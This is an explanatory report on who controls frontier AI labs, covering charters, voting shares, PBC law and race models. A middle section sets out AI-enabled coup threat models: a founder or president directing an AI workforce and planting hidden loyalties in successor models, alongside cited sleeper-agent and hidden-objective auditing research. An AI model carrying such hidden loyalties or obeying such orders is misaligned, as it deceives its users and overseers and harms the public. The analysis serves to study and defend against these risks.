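# Who controls the companies building artificial general intelligence

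## What it means to control an AI lab

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The few companies trying to build it are known as frontier labs, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of their founders argued early on that AGI should not be controlled by one person or one set of shareholders, and they tried to prevent this through company charters, trusts and contracts. Whether those documents give anyone real control depends on company law, who funds the labs, who owns the computers, and how intensely the labs compete.

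Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to both definitions because human cognition, it argues, is not itself general. The disagreement has mattered commercially, since Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once contained a clause under which the arrival of AGI could cut off Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models. The two companies deleted the clause in April 2026, according to *谁在给 AI 付账单* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

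In December 2026 the American frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Chinese companies also train strong models, under a different legal system. All five American companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their large existing businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic started without such businesses, and their dependence on outside money shapes much of what this report describes.

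Most of the money goes on compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. It plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by 2030, according to the Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나*, and its cumulative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030 is forecast to be minus $278 billion. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

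Those commitments are a better guide to Anthropic's need for money than its present losses. Rubio-Licht attributes a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter largely to computing costs, but that is hard to reconcile with revenue of $17 billion and a compute bill of about $10 billion. 정 reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of the year was only $693 million, and that most of its far larger net loss came from convertible notes, a kind of debt that turns into shares. Similar accounting probably explains part of the third-quarter loss. The company still has to find several hundred billion dollars from customers, lenders or investors, and people who supply money on that scale can ask for terms. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, describes how OpenAI's investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless the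 company converted to a more conventional for-profit form.

### The levers

Control of a company consists of separate powers that different people can hold. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Another section of the code gives each share one vote. A company can change both rules in its charter, called the certificate of incorporation, and the labs' more unusual arrangements depend largely on that freedom.

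| Lever | What the holder can do | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares | Receive a part of the profits or of a sale price | Founders, staff, investors |
| Voting shares | Elect directors, approve mergers and changes to the charter | Shareholders, one vote per share unless the charter differs |
| Appointing directors | Decide who sits on the board | Whoever commands most votes; sometimes a trust, a nonprofit or a named investor |
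| Dismissing the chief executive | Change who runs the company day to day | The board |
| Vetoing a release | Stop or delay a new model | The chief executive; sometimes a board committee |
| Holding the model weights | Run, copy or alter the model | The lab; sometimes a partner with a licence |
| Supplying computing power | Set the price, timing and terms of the lab's main input | Cloud companies and chipmakers |
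| Employing scarce researchers | Direct the people who know how to train the models | The lab, for as long as they stay |

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who decides what to release. An AI lab can depart from this arrangement at any step. At OpenAI, for instance, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. Some of the strongest means of controlling a lab lie outside company law.

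Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, even if the lab's directors object. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI without getting a seat on the nonprofit board that then controlled it, and Ebrahim concludes that Microsoft lacked the power to help steer the venture. It did lack that power on the board, but it also obtained rights to use OpenAI's models, and a partner with such rights can keep the technology without winning over the board. 虎嗅网 reports that a licence covering Microsoft's Copilot products now runs to 2032, even if AGI arrives first.

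Compute suppliers have another kind of leverage. According to 정, Anthropic plans to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and has a $161.2 billion equipment lease with the chip company Broadcom. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's cloud than it promised, it still owes a set amount. Google also competes with Anthropic. But the suppliers depend on their customers too. The investor Steve Eisman, cited by 虎嗅网, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for about 70% of the AI-related revenue of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A supplier that put too much pressure on either company would hurt its own revenue.

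Researchers have no formal vote in most companies, but they can resign, and competitors want to hire them. That gives them a collective veto in a crisis, provided they agree and have somewhere else to work. OpenAI's board faced this veto in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave after it dismissed Sam Altman.

### How 2% of the shares can decide everything

Larkfield AI, an invented company, has 1,000 shares. Its founder owns 20 (2%), and investors own the other 980. If each share carries one vote, almost any group of investors can outvote her on every question.

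Suppose a company's charter creates two classes of shares. The investors hold 980 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 20 Class B shares with 50 votes each. She has 1,000 votes to their 980, or 50.5% of the total, so she can fill every seat on the board. Her directors can make her chief executive and dismiss any manager who objects. The investors receive 98 cents of each dollar the company pays out, but they cannot remove her. In general, if all other shares carry one vote each, someone who owns a fraction f of the shares needs more than (1 − f)/f votes per share to outvote everybody else. For a 2% stake, that is more than 49 votes per share.

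The founder could keep control with fewer votes per share if some of the investors' shares had none. If 800 of their shares are non-voting, ten votes on each of her 20 shares give her 200 votes against their 180. Alternatively, the charter could attach the right to appoint most directors to one special share with no claim on profits. The holder of that share could then choose who runs the company without having any economic stake in it.

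Lawyers call such arrangements multi-class shares, and they are common in technology companies. At the dating company Bumble, according to the Delaware judge Laster, a share carries ten votes if it belongs to either of two principal stockholders, the founder Whitney Wolfe Herd and the investment firm Blackstone, and one vote otherwise. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, provides for a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general vote and for non-voting stock held mostly by business partners.

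Secure voting control is attractive at an AI lab because it lets a founder turn down a profitable release that looks dangerous without being replaced by an impatient fund. It also protects a founder who wants to go faster than everyone around her, and she bears little of the financial loss if she is wrong. If a reckless decision costs Larkfield $100 million, her own shares lose about $2 million.

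A percentage of shares is a bad measure of power because control is often not proportional to ownership. OpenAI's nonprofit has a 26% stake but appoints every director of the operating company. Ebrahim writes that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which treats its share of ownership as its share of control.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Larkfield's directors cannot simply do as the founder tells them, because they have fiduciary duties of loyalty (putting the company's interests ahead of their own) and care (finding out the relevant facts before deciding), which are legally binding. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, explains that directors of a Delaware company owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders. (The directors of a charity owe theirs to its charitable purpose, and a state's attorney general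 can enforce them.) Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, even when the decision turns out badly. A shareholder who believes that a lab released a model too soon therefore has a weak case unless the directors had a personal conflict of interest or ignored the evidence they had. Members of the public have no claim under these duties.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance those interests against the public benefit stated in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs.

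Very few people can sue a board for failing to strike that balance. The statute gives people affected by the company's conduct no claim against the directors. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Open Casebook notes that stockholders in ordinary Delaware companies face no such minimum when they sue on the company's behalf. At a private lab, 2% can be an enormous stake. Ebrahim puts OpenAI's value in early 2026 at more than $500 billion, and 2% of that is more than $10 billion. While Larkfield stays private, its founder holds exactly enough shares to sue the directors, whom she chose.

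A plaintiff who gets that far faces a test that is lenient toward directors. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. Owning company stock is not by itself a conflict of interest. The duty to report adds little further constraint. The board must send stockholders a statement on the public benefit at least every two years, but it chooses the objectives and standards, and the Delaware Code leaves publication and outside certification to the company's charter or bylaws.

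A company can also become a PBC, or stop being one, fairly easily. Since 2020, converting has required only a simple majority of the stockholder vote, down from two-thirds, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The subchapter sets no special majority for giving up the status either, so a company that wants to make its purpose harder to abandon has to put a stricter requirement in its charter. A board that gives up revenue to make a model safer can cite the charter when shareholders complain, but the charter poses little risk to a board that chooses the revenue.

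### Why rivalry can lower safety

Even if the person who controls Larkfield is careful by temperament, being careful can put the lab at a disadvantage, because a competitor may build AGI first while Larkfield is still testing. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, contains the best-known formal statement of this problem, an early theoretical model. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

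In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the other teams' precautions do not reduce the risk.

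Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a small part of a gap in ability.

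The report looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n) when µ is less than e × n, and s = 1 otherwise.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The formula comes from weighing two effects of a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε of risk in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects cancel at equilibrium.

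Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at full safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. That adds 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added danger subtracts 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to follow. Both stop cutting at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut of 0.01 would each be 0.005. At that level, the winner causes a disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at full safety.

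With five teams in place of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Lower enmity works in the other direction: two teams with e = 0.5 would choose full safety. What the teams know also matters, and the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 60% |
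| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. More teams make disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others. Knowing only one's own capability is usually safer than knowing everyone's, but the reverse can be true when enmity and µ are both low.

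These percentages illustrate a mechanism, and Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate µ or e for any real company. The teams in their model choose once, all feel the same enmity, and know exactly how much danger each precaution removes. The model has no regulators and no customers who punish a bad product. Each team acts as a single decision-maker, with no board or staff to disagree, so the levers of control can enter the model only through e. A lab controlled by a founder who cannot bear to lose to a particular rival has a higher e than one controlled by a trust that would be content to see another careful lab win.

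Later work has filled some of these gaps. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid a cost that safe ones bear, but the risk falls only on the developer who takes it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves carried a growing chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how people played, and neither did their general appetite for risk, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. They also tended to take more risks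 when behind, though that result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the leader cuts corners when a rival comes close. The experiment suggests that the lab in second place may be the one to watch, though its players were not running companies and endangered only themselves.

If labs race less dangerously when they know less about their rivals, hiding their progress makes everyone safer. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about a race between states, counts secrecy among the harms because it prevents a proper public debate about the risks. Knowing that a rival is close speeds up a race, but in Gan's model, sharing the research itself slows it down. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would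 have agreed on together. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave things out.

Gan's model also quantifies the competitive pressure on three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario as inputs, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that if one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the safety it would get if the rule bound every lab. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed.

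## How control of AI could become control of a country

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the best result is that somebody wins safely, but the losers may disagree because they fear that the winner will rule everyone else. OpenAI's founders were discussing the danger of an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI could let a small group control a population without needing millions of citizens willing to work for it.

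*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could seize state power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. The report argues that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that even established democracies are at risk.

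### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, clerks to pay wages and engineers to keep the power running, and all of them can refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops took Berlin. Workers responded with a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 the South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, but they did not stop lawmakers from meeting and voting the decree down within hours.

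Anyone planning a coup has to win over many people, or at least keep them from interfering, and any of them may reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Their argument concerns future AI systems and future machines for them to operate, since no army can yet do without soldiers.

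Replacing people with AI also makes obedience more uniform. Many people in an army of 100,000 would hesitate to fire on a crowd, but 100,000 copies of one model will probably all respond alike. They could all obey an illegal order, but if the developer has trained the model to refuse such orders, every copy is likely to refuse.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most direct danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could insist that military and government systems put his commands first, and he might get his way during an arms race, when generals are rushing to match a rival country. Long before loyal AI could fight, it could monitor messages, write propaganda and pick out opponents to prosecute, which once took a large secret police force. He could later replace the supporters who helped him into office with AI too, which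 would leave them little to bargain with.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its official users while secretly favouring somebody else. Davidson and colleagues see the greatest risk inside AI companies, whose leaders control how models are made. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any employee knowing.

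Researchers have tested parts of this idea on deliberately altered models. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to conceal a harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) asked four teams to find a hidden objective that had been trained into a model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, failed. Audits can therefore work when auditors have enough access, but these teams examined a model less capable than themselves, made by a developer that wanted them to have a fair chance.

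Exclusive access is dangerous even if the AI has no hidden loyalty. Someone with sole access to the best system could design new weapons, break into military computers or get better political advice than any opponent. Access can narrow for sensible reasons, such as keeping a dangerous model away from criminals, and labs already keep some models for internal use. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders have no comparable system to help them look.

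### A founder takes power

Larkfield, the invented company whose founder holds voting control with 2% of the shares, can show how these dangers might combine.

Larkfield's AI becomes better at research than the company's staff, and the founder lets most of them go. This removes their power to block her decisions by threatening to quit, as OpenAI's employees did to their board in November 2023. The remaining staff could still warn the board, the government or the press, though the board is unlikely to stop her on its own because she chooses its members. The AI could also refuse to help with anything improper, if Larkfield had trained it to.

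Larkfield's chief executive then keeps the newest model inside the company and gives herself a version without the usual restrictions. A government agency could notice this if Larkfield had to report what its best models can do and how it uses its computers. Security controls that bind her as well as junior staff might prevent it. Without such controls, she has her AI workforce give the next generation a hidden loyalty to her. Independent auditors have a reasonable chance of finding that loyalty at first, but the chance shrinks as Larkfield's technology advances beyond theirs.

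Ministries and the armed forces buy the new system because it is the best on the market. If they split their most important contracts among several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one product can do only limited damage. If they depend on Larkfield alone, its founder may eventually control enough military equipment to take the capital and keep other units away. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so she would not need the whole army. At that point, only armed units that do not rely on Larkfield's AI could stop her.

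### A president takes power

The elected president of a hypothetical republic already commands an army and can act mostly in the open. He promises to make government cheaper and replaces tax officials, prosecutors and intelligence analysts with AI. The legislature could require these systems to follow the law and serve no political party. The companies supplying the systems could write the same requirements into their contracts and software.

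The president then uses the systems to find gaps in the constitution and to investigate his critics. Courts can still block him, and voters can remove him, unless his propaganda has drowned out everyone else's. During a border crisis the army rushes to buy autonomous drones, and his aides arrange for the drones to take orders directly from his office. A rule barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup would stop him if it were in force before the drones arrived.

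When the leader loses the next election, he stays in office. A strike achieves little if AI runs the ports and power stations, and the drones carry out orders without the hesitation the South Korean soldiers showed. Foreign governments could threaten him, but people inside the country have few ways left to force him out.

The president's route looks harder to interrupt than the founder's. Larkfield's founder has to deceive people early on, and one good witness could expose her. The president's first steps resemble ordinary administrative reform, and many voters might like them. His main weakness is that he needs a lab to supply the technology, and the lab could refuse if the law lets it.

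### Safeguards

Most of the stopping points in these two stories come from recommendations by Davidson and colleagues. They want developers to write rules against assisting coups into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and to have several independent groups test whether the model follows them. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties, protect their systems against their own executives, and share information and capabilities with several outside parties. They recommend that governments make these measures compulsory, hire technical staff in the legislature as well as the executive branch, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. They advise against merging the labs into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

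They accept that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these protections on the way to a coup. But some are harder to remove, such as restrictions that a supplier has built into software the government uses. Protections may also prevent a tempting opportunity from arising. And as long as nobody knows who will have the advantage, every powerful person has a reason to want the others restrained.

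The rule that AI should obey the law can be hard to apply. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and a loyal legislature can make an abuse legal. The rule can also conflict with other safety work. Many researchers want people to be able to correct or shut down any AI system, and a system that refuses its owner's orders is partly outside its owner's control. The conflict is smaller if the system may only refuse to act, as many of the people who defeated the 1920 Kapp Putsch in Germany did, and may never act on its own.

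### Why a small lead could grow

A lab can hardly have exclusive access to powerful capabilities if its rivals match each new model within months. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how the leading lab could still pull away. If growth becomes faster than exponential, a small lead gets proportionally larger over time, even when all the labs follow the same growth path.

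If two developers follow the same path three months apart and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 19% ahead, because 2 to the power of 3/12 is 1.19. But if AI speeds up research so much that each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then six, then three), the lead grows. Capability that starts at 1 reaches 24/(24 − t) after t months, so the leader is (27 − t)/(24 − t) times as capable as the follower, which rises as t approaches 24.

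| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 21 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| 23 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 4 times |

In the last row, the follower is still three months behind, but much more happens in three months. The formula goes to infinity at month 24, which is impossible in practice, so something must slow the leader down before then. The follower can then catch up, unless the leader has already used its temporary advantage to gain something lasting, such as control of an army.

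Whether AI is speeding up AI research in this way is disputed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research and development process as a whole. Google DeepMind was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

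These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic was estimating a share of the work and Google was assessing speed. If AI finished 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would run about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Real research does not divide so neatly, and Claude also helps people with the work they lead, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

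Google's position then became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant the help with particular tasks that the October report had acknowledged, or the situation may have changed since then. Google had an interest in both statements. An executive has reason to make progress sound impressive, and a safety report that found rapid acceleration could create pressure for stricter precautions.

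Other measurements suggest that the effect is growing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also cites the testing organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete had been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven. This fits the table's assumption that the doubling time shrinks, although the ability to complete longer software tasks does not translate directly into political power.

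Experts who met in July 2025 to discuss automated AI research heard two views of it, according to *When AI Builds AI* by Newman, Khan and colleagues. Some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as a mundane extension of existing research software. Investors are betting heavily on acceleration. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has called the industry's enormous spending a bet on AI that improves AI and conceded that current revenue cannot justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

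### What stands in the way

Several labs now have similar capabilities, and they could check one another. If Larkfield's product behaved suspiciously, a competitor could sell the government a tool to examine it. This protection holds unless acceleration continues for a long time. In the table, the follower still has two-thirds of the leader's capability at month 18. New companies could add to the competition, but some depend on the large existing ones. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI, has backing and computing power from Google. Rival labs offer less protection against a president, who can pressure all of them at once.

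Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make exclusive access harder to maintain. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Stanger (2026) writes that a laptop chip Nvidia and Microsoft announced in May can run a 120-billion-parameter model on a home computer. A government cannot easily take such models back from its citizens. But a laptop can run very few copies, while a large lab can run millions and may have a better, unreleased model. Open models would be more useful to a newspaper investigating the president than to a crowd facing his drones.

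AI also needs chips and electricity, and a lab that rents its computers can lose them. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully automates its own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. Even then, a lab would depend on its suppliers. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, foreign countries could also pressure the leading country's government by threatening to restrict parts needed for chipmaking unless they got access to its model weights. But suppliers have to notice the danger first, and chips already installed keep working after deliveries stop, so a blockade might take effect too late to stop a sudden coup.

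The state's monopoly on force is the best reason to doubt that a company could take over a country. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of AGI project to become a de facto world government, because its own government starts with far more military power, can monitor it and can seize it. This argument is weaker if the army depends on the company's AI, and it doesn't apply to a head of state who already commands the army. Shareholders can't be counted on to restrain a chief executive whom the AI obeys, because, Forethought warns, such an executive could start ignoring the board and the largest investors.

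The threat model also depends on developers being able to make powerful AI do what they want. If they cannot, a would-be dictator might hand power to a system that nobody controls. The dictator's plan would then fail, but the attempt would be no less dangerous for everyone else.

### Power that builds up slowly

AI companies could also gain great political power without anyone attempting a coup. A coup is a deliberate seizure of power, usually illegal and over within days or weeks, but power can also concentrate slowly through legal sales, donations and contracts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly distinguishes deliberate coups from an unintentional seizure of power, in which governments come to rely on a company's advanced AI for critical strategic operations. This could happen because officials keep choosing the product that works best.

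A lab with more customers can buy more chips, train a better model and attract still more customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that such advantages compound, notes that a few cloud providers already control the necessary infrastructure, and calls the resulting concentration nearly impossible to reverse. That last claim is probably too strong, since American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and a settlement with the government split up AT&T in 1984. But an AI company could be harder to break up if its models did the government's legal work and intelligence analysis, which neither Standard Oil nor AT&T did.

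Wealth and expertise also give companies influence over the rules that govern them. According to Stanger, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI in July 2026, and within days the White House was reported to be reviewing a plan based on the same template. This does not prove that Hassabis caused the review, and Stanger considers his plan much better than the government's improvised interventions. But she objects that a company that creates its own overseer can also decide what the overseer may examine. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which Mark Zuckerberg did not consult before he abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025.

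Dependence makes such power hard to challenge. Stanger notes that users cannot move their history with one company's AI to a competitor. Leading universities, which could be independent critics, increasingly rely on frontier labs for computing power and research credits. Stanger compares the labs to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. The comparison is loose, since no AI lab has an army, but it shows that a company can acquire the functions of a state over many years while its own government tolerates it.

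Lawful lobbying and customer lock-in call for competition law, limits on political spending and a right for users to move their data, because searching a model for hidden loyalties does not address them. Buying from several suppliers helps against both hidden loyalties and lawful influence, because it makes a government less dependent on any one lab and limits how much of the state a single compromised system could reach. This is much easier to do before a government has replaced the officials who know how to work without AI.

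## DeepMind's attempt to keep AGI out of Google's sole control

Before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, DeepMind's founders were trying to stop one company from deciding alone what would happen to AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the lab in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. They wanted Google's money and computers without giving Google full control, and they spent much of the next seven years negotiating for that, until Google called off the talks in 2021.

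Much of what is publicly known about the negotiation comes from Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Hassabis, who published *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist* in March 2026. Other details come from former insiders, most of them anonymous.

### The terms of the sale

Google never disclosed the price. People familiar with the deal have put it at about $650 million, while *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives $600 million. Accounts also differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. People who knew about the decision say the founders expected the sale to help the company survive and give them time for science. If Hodson is right, Hassabis could have turned Google down, which would help explain how much he got it to accept.

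He spent much of 2013 on the terms, under which DeepMind would operate separately from its new parent. Suleyman recalled in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that the founders also made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology. One of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on the panel, but DeepMind did not publish the members' names.

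Google had therefore bought DeepMind while agreeing to share control of the AGI that DeepMind existed to build. The agreement had two weak points, although a person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

The board's power would have taken effect only when DeepMind's technology became AGI. Somebody would have had to decide when that had happened, and researchers still disagree about what AGI means. Programs that beat every human at Go or predict the shapes of proteins are not AGI, so Google could have used a long series of valuable systems without ever triggering the board's power. OpenAI and Microsoft later wrote a clause that also depended on achieving AGI, and eventually deleted it.

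The agreement may also have been hard to enforce. DeepMind, the other party to the contract, would have had the clearest right to sue Google for breaking it, but Google owned DeepMind after the sale and could have replaced the directors who voted to sue. The founders or the outside members of the board may have had rights of their own, but the text of the agreement has never become public.

### A board with nothing to decide

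The ethics and safety board met in August 2015 at Elon Musk's SpaceX and decided nothing. One likely reason is that it had little to decide, since its main power concerned a technology that did not exist. DeepMind's best-known achievement at the time was software that had taught itself to play Atari games. If the founders had also given the board routine business, such as approving each year's riskiest experiments, its members would have had practice making decisions together before they faced a hard one.

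Another difficulty is that people who understand a lab's work well enough to judge it can often use what they learn somewhere else. Musk invested about $8 million in DeepMind in 2013, as a way, he said, to monitor the progress of AI. Before the end of 2015 he had helped found OpenAI, a competitor.

Suleyman later raised the same problem about academics. A doctoral student who gets access to a lab's models to audit them may be working for a rival a couple of years later. He leaned towards hiring firms like those that companies pay to break into their own computer systems. Such firms lose business if they leak clients' secrets, but they can still say publicly whether a client meets a standard.

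### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a holding company, Alphabet, that could own several businesses. Its self-driving car unit, Waymo, soon became one of them. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be another, with protections that Waymo did not need. This campaign for independence, called Project Mario, produced several designs.

One proposal was a board with nine seats: three for DeepMind, three for Alphabet and three for independent members. A majority required five votes, so either company would have needed at least two of the independent members to win a vote without the other. Alphabet could not have forced through a release that DeepMind and two independent members opposed, nor could DeepMind's founders have controlled the company alone.

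Such a board is vulnerable to whoever can appoint or remove its independent members. British company law lets shareholders dismiss a director by a simple majority, whatever the director's contract says, although a company's articles can give some shares extra votes in that decision. If Alphabet had remained the only shareholder and the articles had offered no such protection, it could have replaced the independent members after losing a single board vote.

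The founders' more radical design, which they called a "global interest company", had no shareholders. Suleyman described it to 80,000 Hours as a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. The members usually elect the directors, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. DeepMind's version would have paid no dividends and would have been able to spend a large part of its income on scientific and social projects. Its charter would have set out an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and its directors would have had a legal duty to consider everyone with a stake in their decisions.

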